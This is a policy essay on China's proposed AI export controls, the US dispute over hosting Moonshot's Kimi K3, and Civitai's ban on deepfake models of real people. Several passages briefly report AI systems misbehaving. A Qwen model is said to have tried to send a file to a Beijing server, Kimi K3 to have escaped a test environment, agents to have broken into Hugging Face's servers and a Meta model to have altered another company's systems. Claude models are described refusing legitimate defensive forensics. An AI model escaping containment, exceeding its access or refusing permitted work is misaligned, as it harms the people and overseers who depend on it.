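The condition about foreign owners follows a dispute over Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Chinese authorities used their investment review powers to force the companies to undo the deal. Export controls would give the authorities another legal basis for doing so in a similar case.

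DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within a week of the announcement, according to a social media account of the state broadcaster. The Business Times calls this "approval" in the headline of its report, *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), but the post says the companies had registered and completed the procedures for open-sourcing their technology and authorising its use overseas.

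The account had an interest in reassuring the industry, and added that AI companies could carry on business as usual. Still, the two cases suggest that the process can be quick, though they do not show how the ministry would treat a release it disliked. ChinaTalk's October list included no DeepSeek model above two trillion parameters, so the company may have registered because of a ranking or a new model, or as a precaution.

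### Why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed

DeepSeek and MiniMax could register only because the announcement created the registration system. The other changes that autumn are harder to attribute to the proposal.

On 16 November, the day after the consultation closed, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max through its API and its own apps but did not publish the weights. Earlier Qwen flagships had open weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba promised smaller open-weight models in the same series. The decision matters to many developers because more new derivative models are built on Qwen than on any other model family.

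The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, so it exceeds the size limit. But the proposal is a weak explanation for why Alibaba would withhold it, because the rule was still a draft and, even when final, would offer an automatic licence for publication. Alibaba might also face the paperwork if it keeps the weights private. TecAdmin lists API prices for Singapore and Virginia, and if Alibaba runs the model on its own computers there, it has already exported the weights as the ministry defines export.

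Alibaba also had commercial reasons to keep the model closed, since other companies could have hosted a published model and competed with Alibaba's cloud business for paying users. Security may have played a part too. In October the AI company Cohere said that a smaller open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test.

Another possibility is that officials privately pressed Alibaba to withhold Qwen4-Max. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) cites three people who said Chinese officials had met leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, over the month before 8 July. They discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, open and closed, including models not yet released. Alibaba therefore knew what the government was considering well before October, but there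 is no public evidence that officials asked it to withhold the model.

### Weaker hacking skills

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, eight days after the ministries published their proposal. The company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data and reinforcement learning tasks. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these changes, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Indian Express.

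The changes raised the model's failure rate on the test from 9.5 to 19 per cent. K3.1 Pro still did better than the previous Kimi model, so anyone who switched got a more capable hacking tool. People with suitable data might also be able to restore some of the lost skill by fine-tuning.

Eight days is very little time to change the training data, retrain a model of this size and test the result. The announcement itself is therefore unlikely to have prompted Moonshot's decision, though earlier talks between government and industry could have. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would push cyber capability beyond what already existed.

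The proposal also did not stop Moonshot from publishing a very large model, K3.1 Pro. It builds on the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), and Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked it as the best model with downloadable weights on 3 December.

Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, and Alibaba removed attack data when it trained Qwen4-Max. The reporters Ding and Anderson describe these changes as following the government's proposal. They also report several earlier causes for concern. Zhipu had carried out security reviews before it published GLM-5.3 in August. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. American companies had for months been limiting access to their most capable hacking models. In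 October, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

Chinese developers might well have made the same changes without Announcement 48. If the ministries adopt it, though, developers will have a lasting reason to continue, because a large model with limited hacking ability could get an automatic licence, while one able to write sufficiently dangerous malware might fall under the export ban.

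### Why the home government has the most power

Just before a release, only the developer has the complete weights, and the Commerce Ministry can call most of China's leading developers into a single meeting.

The developer's home government has the clearest authority over whether model weights are released. China can order Moonshot to keep its weights private because the company, its managers and much of its property are in China. The United States lacks that power, but it can restrict the chips Moonshot rents or tell American companies not to use its models.

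The US government has used similar authority over an American developer. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable after the company added safeguards. It could act after launch and then reverse its decision because Anthropic still held the weights, an option China does not have with Kimi K3.

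A government can lose this power if the developer leaves the country. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, a commentary in a state newspaper, complains about a leading Chinese video-generation company that closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its whole team and technology to the United States. It blames American investment rules, which had led some funds to demand such moves. The new registration requirement for foreign takeovers and technology transfers should make it harder for companies still in China to do the same.

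China also cannot stop an American or European developer from publishing a model as capable as one it has held back.

### Preventing misuse or keeping an advantage

The Commerce Ministry says it wants to keep AI safe and under human control. The ministry warns that non-state actors or malicious entities could use AI-generated malware against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. It adds that most AI technology will remain free to export and that the controls target no particular country.

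Other observers think China's government is protecting valuable technology. Charles Li, chief analyst at the cybersecurity research group TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that China increasingly regards the cyber capabilities of its models as strategic assets. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary that supports the policy, describes the listed technologies as national assets and bargaining chips against American controls. Even Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* cites Chinese analysts who want to stop core technologies from leaving the country.

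The list supports both views. The proposed bans on exporting malware generators and methods for making pathogens more dangerous are easy to justify on safety grounds, but the controls on solar panels and memory chips are not. The ranking test applies to any model among the world's best, whether or not it is dangerous.

The ministries would make it easier to publish a model openly than to deliver it privately to one foreign customer, which fits neither view well. A government mainly worried about misuse would be most cautious about publishing weights, since anyone can then remove the safeguards. A government that wanted to keep its technology from rivals would also be wary, because publication would give rivals access to it.

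One explanation is that Beijing values the influence it gains when people abroad build on Chinese models. The ministry presents open technology as a way to help poorer countries, and promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China has promoted. Automatic licences would let most releases continue while giving the government advance notice and a way to stop an exceptional one. In May, Chinese legal experts had discussed a stricter system that would keep the most sensitive models private or within China. The October draft is milder, but the government could tighten it by changing the thresholds or the conditions for automatic licences.

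### Foreign users who depend on Chinese models

Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of language-model downloads from Hugging Face over a year, according to a Hugging Face report that CGTN (2026) cites. People who already have these models can keep using and modifying them, but they cannot be sure that they will be able to download the next generation. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains this problem for Indian companies that build on DeepSeek and Qwen.

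If a developer offers the new model only through an API, a foreign company can still use it, but must send its data to the provider and accept the provider's prices and rules. A bank or hospital that wanted to run an unpublished model on its own computers would need the developer to obtain an ordinary licence. The wait and the risk of refusal could rule out a Chinese model even where it was the best choice.

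Inference providers outside China face a similar problem. They can host Kimi K3 because Moonshot published its weights, but they can't host Qwen4-Max unless Alibaba gives them the weights. With fewer new models to host, they would compete less on price, and their customers would probably pay more.

Smaller models are a partial alternative. Alibaba has promised open-weight versions of Qwen4, and many companies do not need a model with trillions of parameters. Those that do can keep copies of the best current weights and check whether their products also work with models from other countries. Switching base models usually means repeating the fine-tuning and testing, so a company that has already prepared a replacement would face less disruption if a Chinese developer stopped publishing.

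## The American dispute over who may host Kimi K3

The American government cannot stop Moonshot AI from publishing a model, but it can give orders to the American companies that run Moonshot's models or buy products built on them. In July 2026, when Kimi K3 turned out to rival the best American models, officials in Washington began to discuss using that power.

### Proposals from 2025 return

Most of the ideas in the dispute were a year old. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. The department also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect American supply chains. The White House considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security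 and accepted liability for a breach. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning. Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped all of these efforts.

Some of those officials had left by the time Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026. The model debuted at the top of a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*). Officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. On 21 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States could sanction foreign developers that stole from American companies (SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026)).

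The administration did not want to oppose open models in general. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation as part of open innovation and condemned only covert, industrial-scale copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Officials also distanced themselves from reports of a complete ban. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios to expect something "slower and more durable", consisting of procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure on American users.

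### Fitting two trillion parameters into memory

Rules for hosts have more effect on very large models, because few people can run one themselves. A computer has to keep a model's weights in memory while it works, and the space they take up is

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Two trillion parameters need 1 terabyte of memory at 4 bits each and 2 terabytes at 8 bits. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the newer B300 has 288. The table shows how many chips it takes to hold the weights alone.

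| Model | Size of weights | H100s needed | B300s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 4 bits | 3.5 gigabytes | 1 | 1 |
| 2 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 1 terabyte | 13 | 4 |
| 2 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 2 terabytes | 25 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion), 4 bits | 1.4 terabytes | 18 | 5 |

A host also needs memory for the text its customers are working on. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so hosting K3 takes one server of B300s or three of H100s.

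K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, and at 4 bits each those would fit on a single H100. But the next token may use different parameters, so all the weights have to be accessible. Someone with one chip could keep the rest on a disk and fetch the parameters as they are needed. If the disk delivers 10 gigabytes a second, fetching the 52 gigabytes for each token takes about five seconds, and a 500-word answer takes about an hour.

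Ordinary server memory is much faster, and a machine reading from it at 500 gigabytes a second could produce the same answer in a little over a minute. The machine would need at least 1.4 terabytes of this memory, nearly three times as much as the median machine in the Pluralis training run had. K3's size therefore leaves most people dependent on hosts, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could buy such a machine.

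Renting is easier than buying. At $4 an hour per chip, three servers of H100s would cost about $96 an hour. Many people could afford that for an afternoon, but they would still need a cloud company to rent them the servers.

### How much of the traffic is Chinese

Hosts already run Chinese models at large scale. Chinese models processed about 61 per cent of all tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2026, according to National Law Review. Their share of enterprise use was lower, but had been at least 30 per cent every week since February, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the three most popular models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese.

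These shares cover only OpenRouter's traffic, all of which goes to hosts, so they do not measure how much people use open models on private machines. They also include requests to Chinese developers' own servers, which an American rule for hosts would not cover. The memory calculation is better evidence that most individual K3 users depend on a host. It is harder to tell whether large companies do, since they can afford their own servers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found wide use of Chinese models across the American economy, much of it hard to track.

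### What a host can log and refuse

An inference provider can store every prompt and answer, along with the customer's account and payment details, and use software to look for signs of misuse. It can refuse a request, limit how much a customer sends, close the account or report suspected misuse to the police.

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic discovered people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that it banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this because Claude runs on systems it oversees. A company that hosts K3 for others can similarly see how its own customers use the model, even though Moonshot cannot.

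The host can also run safeguards outside the model, such as a filter that checks each answer before the customer sees it. A customer who only sends prompts cannot remove that filter. Some customers will find ways to trick it, but the host can use those attempts to improve it.

Hosts don't have to do any of this. Featherless advertises that it keeps no logs, which customers with confidential data may prefer. A suspicious customer can also split requests among several providers so that none of them sees the whole project.

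Cloud companies that only rent out servers know who is paying and how many chips the customer uses, but they do not normally inspect the customer's files. A government could easily stop a large cloud company from offering K3 as a ready-made service, but it would be harder to stop a customer from renting three empty servers and copying the weights onto them. The cloud company could scan for K3's exact files, but fine-tuning or recompressing the model would change them.

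If one host drops K3, its customers can move to another as soon as that host has enough free servers. Moving is much quicker than finding a new bank was for the spam sellers. A rule covering all American hosts would send some of the traffic abroad, where American investigators would have more trouble obtaining any logs.

### Making hosts liable

The proposed executive order would bind American hosts whether or not Moonshot cooperated. Its effect would depend on what hosts had to guarantee. A host can follow good security practices, but it cannot prove that a model with trillions of parameters has no hidden flaws. If the order required such proof, cautious companies would stop offering Chinese models, and the order would in practice ban those models without explicitly prohibiting them.

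Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, thought a milder version of this was likely. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes a passage in which Ball writes that officials need only create enough regulatory risk to make every regulated business back away, but should not scare off the biggest cloud companies, because start-ups would then turn to "sketchier providers".

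Ball's warning also applies to monitoring. A large cloud company has security staff, a reputation to protect and experience responding to court orders. If fear of liability stops it from hosting Kimi K3, customers who still want the model will use companies that are less able or less willing to watch for misuse.

### Refusing to buy

Procurement rules bind federal agencies and their contractors. By December the government had used them against DeepSeek but not against Moonshot.

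The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they already had. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) says the order took effect on 24 July but that the department did not publish it until 20 October. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the secretary's letter to 26 June. The Department of War and the director of national intelligence issued similar orders, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

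One of the civilian order's main reasons is that DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the government can demand it. That is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's own app and API, but a weak one to avoid a copy of its weights on an American server, which need not send anything to China. The order still covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", so an agency can't comply just by changing hosts.

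Contractors must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors have supplied or used such products, and report any they find within three business days. This requirement only works if contractors know what their software contains. Cursor's customers did not know that Composer 2 was built on Kimi until a user found the name in its traffic, and a contractor could miss a DeepSeek derivative in the same way.

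The rules still allowed other Chinese models. Reuters reported in September that a government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations, according to The Straits Times. In November the two House committees recommended extending the restrictions beyond DeepSeek. In their report, they also called for removing Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The recommendations are not binding unless Congress or the administration adopts them.

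### The Entity List and sanctions

The Entity List mainly restricts what others may export to a company. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for it to get advanced American technology, including Nvidia's best chips. Zhipu's experience suggests that listing a developer does not cut off American access to it, although Axios describes the effect that way. Zhipu is on the list, yet in June it published GLM-5.2 with open weights under the permissive MIT licence. Anyone in the United States could download the model, and evaluators at the government's standards institute judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

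Listing the developer could still make American companies nervous. National Law Review warns that a company with export obligations may break the rules by how it interacts with a Chinese model. The risk would be greater for a host that sent technical fixes to a listed developer than for a customer who only downloaded public files.

In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than a hundred other Chinese firms to the list. The administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Diplomacy can therefore stop a listing even after the responsible officials have approved it.

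Sanctions could go further, because the strictest ones forbid Americans to do almost any business with the target. They might affect K3's hosts through Moonshot's licence, which requires a large inference provider to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling access to K3. If Moonshot were under such sanctions, a large American provider could not lawfully sign or pay for that agreement, and would have to stop hosting K3 or ignore the licence. A small host needs no agreement, and someone who already has the weights may need no further dealings with Moonshot.

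### What came of the threats

Reuters found that by mid-November American officials had not taken punitive action against Chinese AI companies. They were discussing another way to influence buyers, by requiring American companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The requirement would apply to Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Companies could not disclose their use of a Chinese-derived model if they did not know its origin, but the requirement might persuade well-known brands to switch to other models.

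| Measure | Whom it would bind | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for hosting | American inference providers and clouds | Not issued |
| Supply-chain rules | American companies using Chinese open models | Drafted in 2025, not issued |
| Procurement ban | Federal agencies and contractors | In force for DeepSeek, not for Kimi |
| Entity List | Companies exporting to the listed developer | Zhipu listed, Moonshot not |
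| Sanctions | Americans dealing with the developer | Threatened, not imposed |
| Public disclosure | American companies using Chinese models | Under discussion |

The chip rule was the measure that most clearly threatened Moonshot. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that it could delay the company's next flagship model. The rule does not affect the K3 weights that American hosts already have.

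### Who would a ban stop?

Tony Peng, who writes about Chinese AI, argues that published weights spread around the world within minutes. In Peng's view, an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the model.

*US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes this argument and rejects it. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes banning open models as a class but argues that a safety review means little unless the government can ban a model that fails it. People need a repository such as Hugging Face to find the weights and a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and both are subject to American law. A ban would push the model underground, where ordinary companies and users would be unlikely to seek it out. MacCarthy compares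 such a ban to laws against guns and child pornography, which governments keep even though some criminals still obtain them.

The comparison with guns is weak because people can copy files almost for free. Child pornography is a better comparison because it also consists of files. Legal pressure on large websites makes it harder to find, even though it does not remove every copy. Repositories can take down models in the same way.

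MacCarthy's case is also stronger for K3 than for a 7-billion-parameter model, which people can download quickly and run without a cloud company. But MacCarthy accepts that foreign companies and data centres outside American jurisdiction are a problem, and proposes cooperating with China on it. The two governments already work together against child pornography networks and online scams. MacCarthy adds that Chinese developers would have a reason to accept Washington's safety rules if these were a condition of selling in the American market.

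Like other partial barriers, a ban would work best against common, less serious abuse, which supports MacCarthy's position. It would do little against a few capable people, such as state hackers, who can buy servers or rent them in a country that does not enforce the ban. It would also deprive companies like DoorDash of a cheap model to stop misuse that most of them have no interest in.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees with Peng on this point. Critics had accused Anthropic of trying to get its cheaper competitors banned. On 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the bad actors, so stopping them from using Chinese models would mainly protect American AI companies from competition (The Decoder's *Anthropic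 CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*).

Amodei still considers powerful open models more dangerous than closed ones because they lack a provider's safeguards and nobody can recall them. Defenders can use open models too, but he expects attackers to have a large advantage in biology, because a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while building defences would take years. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for both open and closed models, tighter chip controls, and action against unauthorised distillation.

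The mandatory testing Amodei proposes also has an enforcement problem. If Moonshot refused to submit a model, or published one that had failed, the American government would still have to decide whether to stop American companies from hosting it, although the testing would make that decision better informed.

### The industry letter

The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia published on 24 July with 25 signatories, argues against broad restrictions. It warns that relying on a few closed models would weaken competition, give a few providers control of critical technology and create "single points of failure". Open weights let customers keep control of their data, adapt a model to their needs and change suppliers.

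The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights they publish and that altered versions are hard to trace. It responds that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models and help fix them. On distillation, it asks for narrow legal and commercial remedies that would not restrict the technique itself.

Hugging Face's experience supports the claim about defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face tried to use AI to investigate. Anthropic's closed models refused to help reverse-engineer the attack because their safeguards misclassified the work as an attempt to exploit a system. Hugging Face instead ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, as the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* recounts. One incident cannot show whether open models help defenders more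 than attackers overall, but it does show that a ban would deprive some defenders of a useful tool, in addition to costing money.

The signatories also had commercial reasons to sign. A later version of the letter on Microsoft's website has many more signatories, including Amazon, Google and specialised hosts such as Together AI, Fireworks AI and Featherless. Liability for hosting would fall directly on companies like these. Nvidia sells chips to many of them, and DoorDash uses Kimi. OpenAI signed too, though The Decoder reports claims that it was still lobbying against open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei disputed the letter's claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

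Smaller companies had made a similar argument two days earlier, when the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies warned that a ban would raise American start-ups' costs while their foreign rivals kept access to every model. The Atlantic Council adds that a ban would have to specify whether it covers an American company running the model on its own servers, a version improved by an American start-up, or a derivative hosted in Europe.

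The warning about concentration also applies within the open-weight market. If a liability rule drove out small hosts and left two or three cloud companies, the government would have fewer companies to supervise, but customers would have less choice when one of them failed or raised its prices.

### Switching off a closed model

A month before K3 appeared, the Commerce Department showed that it has much more power over a closed model than over an open-weight one. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, reports that the government cited national security. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models worldwide.

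A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. The first letter had taken the models away from most of the world for almost three weeks. National Law Review notes that nothing about the order appeared in the Federal Register, where the government normally publishes its rules.

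The order's legal basis was open to question. Export controls traditionally apply when an item moves from one country to another, but as Tech Policy Press explains, the weights of leading closed models typically stay on servers in the United States while foreign customers use the models remotely. The order still worked at once because a single company could carry it out.

It also gave foreign customers a reason to want models that Washington could not switch off. French President Macron warned at the G7 summit that the power to switch models off would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies building on their products. Lawfare reports that the Japanese developer Sakana advertised its new model as free of export-control risk, and that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to use open weights to control their own fate. By using this power against Anthropic,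 Washington may therefore have helped Moonshot, which released its weights less than a month after Fable returned.

No such letter could have taken K3 offline after 27 July, even if every American host had received one. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one such chokepoint, since a developer needs many of them for each new model. A large host is only partly one, because its customers can switch to another host.

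### Leaving open models out of the August review

In August the White House set up a programme for reviewing powerful models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies may voluntarily submit closed models, which the government then examines under agreed security terms. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, which states that it does not restrict open models after their release.

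This is because the programme depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and Moonshot has little need for it. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that such a programme "was never going to be the right tool" for K3 or Qwen. He regarded limits on the use of Chinese models as a separate fight about access and procurement.

That reasoning does not cover American developers of open models. MacCarthy understands the programme to exclude them too, and cites Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because of an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in reviewing version 1.1 but exempting version 1.2 because its weights would be public.

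If anything, the open version needs the earlier review. Anthropic added safeguards to Fable after release, but Meta could not add them to every copy of an open model. Reviewers would have to test what the model can do without its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A review would still be worthwhile, because Meta could change its mind about publishing.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, told Axios that the exclusion could help Chinese open-source companies. Reviews of American closed developers are officially voluntary, but MacCarthy thinks the threat of another export order makes them hard to refuse. Moonshot faces no such review in Washington, and its customers can keep using K3.

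### Licences and free speech

A government could try to act earlier by requiring a licence to publish powerful weights. In the United States, this faces an objection under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If weights count as speech, the licence requirement would be a prior restraint, because people would need the government's permission before speaking, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints.

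The objection goes back to the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption code online. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on source code. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the court reached a final decision.

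Courts have allowed some restrictions on publishing programs. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. Weights may be closer to that program than to Bernstein's code, since people read source code to learn how something works but can learn very little from reading trillions of numbers. But researchers do study weights and publish altered ones to share their findings. It is unclear which comparison a court would accept.

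American export policy has so far not addressed the question. In January 2025, BIS issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted published weights because BIS judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks at the time. BIS moved to withdraw the rule that May, before companies had to comply with it.

The free-speech objection is weaker against some of the measures discussed for K3. A procurement ban is easier to defend because the government has wide freedom to decide what it buys. Officials could argue that rules for inference providers regulate conduct rather than speech, since these providers run a commercial service that answers customers' requests. An order forcing Hugging Face to delete K3 would probably face the strongest challenge of the three, because a repository that offers the weights for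 download is much closer to a publisher.

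## Civitai, its payment processors and deepfake models

The owner of a repository can remove a model from its own site without a court order or a new law. In May 2025 Civitai, an American site where people share image models, banned every model of a real person. Payment companies had pressed it for months to restrict sexual content, and it was about to lose the ability to accept card payments. The ban is the best-documented attempt to govern small derivative models through the site that distributes them.

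### Teaching an image model one face

The image models on Civitai start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture matching the user's text remains. A general model can generate a woman on a beach, but it cannot generate a particular private person, because its training data included few or no labelled photographs of her. An adapter enables the model to generate her face.

Most of these adapters use a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores its weights in large tables. LoRA leaves each table W as it is and adds the product of two much narrower ones:

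new table = W + B × A

If W is 3,000 by 3,000, it holds 9 million weights. B might be 3,000 by 16 and A 16 by 3,000, for a total of 96,000 weights, about 1 per cent as many. Training changes only A and B. The software adds noise to photographs of the person, has the model try to remove it, and adjusts A and B until the results look more like the originals. The photographs' captions usually contain a trigger, a word or phrase that the model learns to associate with that face. Anyone who later types the trigger gets new pictures of the person in whatever scene they describe.

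At that ratio, an adapter for a 24-gigabyte model is about a quarter of a gigabyte. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found that some makers had used as few as 20 photographs. The paper also cites a tutorial's claim that training takes 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which the best gaming computers have.

Users can load the same adapter into different base models. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* describes adapters of politicians, with file names showing that they were made for BigLust, a model used mainly to make pornography. The adapter supplies the face and BigLust supplies the rest of the image, so the adapter can be trained entirely on ordinary photographs. A site that checks only the pictures advertising the file may find nothing wrong with it.

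*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined bounties on Civitai, which are requests that users post with a reward, and found that most were for LoRA adapters rather than finished pictures. Of the requests for deepfakes, realistic synthetic images of identifiable people, 86 per cent were for adapters, according to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*. The buyer of an adapter can make any number of pictures with it and give the file to others.

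### Almost 35,000 models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, counted models on Civitai a few months before the ban. They first used the site's API to list every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", and found 34,439 by the end of December 2024, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

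About half of the 2,804 uploaders shared a single model. The rest uploaded 96 per cent of the models, with one person uploading 975. Tips totalled about $1,500, or four cents a model, so very few uploaders can have done it for the money.

The researchers then examined more closely 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of open image models, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out little-used variants and read the names and descriptions of the rest. Just over 2,000 were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96 per cent of those people were women. Hugging Face hosted fewer than 200 of these models, and Civitai hosted the rest. Flux came out in August 2024, but by that December, 44 per cent of the new Flux adapters on Civitai were deepfake models.

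The study cannot show how many people used the models to make sexual images. The researchers generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, and nobody can see what people do with a model on their own computers. About 15 per cent of the "Celebrity" models also had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had the tag "nude". Uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags, because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, though it allowed models that could produce them as long as the preview pictures were decent. The count also depends on uploaders' tags and misses models shared privately.

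Hugging Face already had the stricter rule, which prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent in any description they examined. Hugging Face hosted deepfake models despite its rule, which suggests that it acted mainly when someone complained.

### From an ultimatum to a ban

Civitai earns money from memberships and from Buzz, a currency that users spend to generate images on the site. It needs a payment processor to accept cards. According to Civitai (2025), processors told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments.

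Civitai first tried smaller concessions. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that in April it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, stopped creators from earning money on content showing real people, and made that content harder to find. These changes did not satisfy its payment processor. Civitai told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that they had three days left to pay by card, but the processor left a day early without warning.

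Civitai banned depictions of real people on 22 May, the day its card payments stopped. Its *Policy Update* (2025) calls the ban a requirement for continuing talks with "specialist payment partners". The old processor had already decided to leave, so the ban was meant to attract a new one. The company also cited the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. Because the law and the payment trouble came at the same time, it is impossible to say how much each contributed to the ban.

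The ban covered any picture or model of a real person, pornographic or not. It even covered fan art of Indiana Jones, because Harrison Ford played him.

Civitai sold annual memberships and bulk packs of Buzz before the cut-off, then turned to cryptocurrency and gift cards. It expected to accept cards again within a month, but did not do so until October. The number of people buying Buzz fell 53 per cent, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Many users evidently did not want the trouble of paying another way, like the VDOS customers who did not switch to Bitcoin.

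Civitai resumed card payments through the processor Stripe, but only on Civitai Green, a separate version of the site without sexual content. The main site kept its adult material and its other payment methods. Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) credits the Stripe deal to better moderation, which now included software for recognising celebrities. According to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, the company made civitai.com the safe-for-work site in April 2026 and moved mature content to civitai.red.

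The processors therefore had real power over Civitai, which lost more than half of its paying customers, but little over most of the people who made the adapters. Those people were mostly unpaid, and anyone who had downloaded an adapter could run it at home without buying Buzz.

### Where the models went

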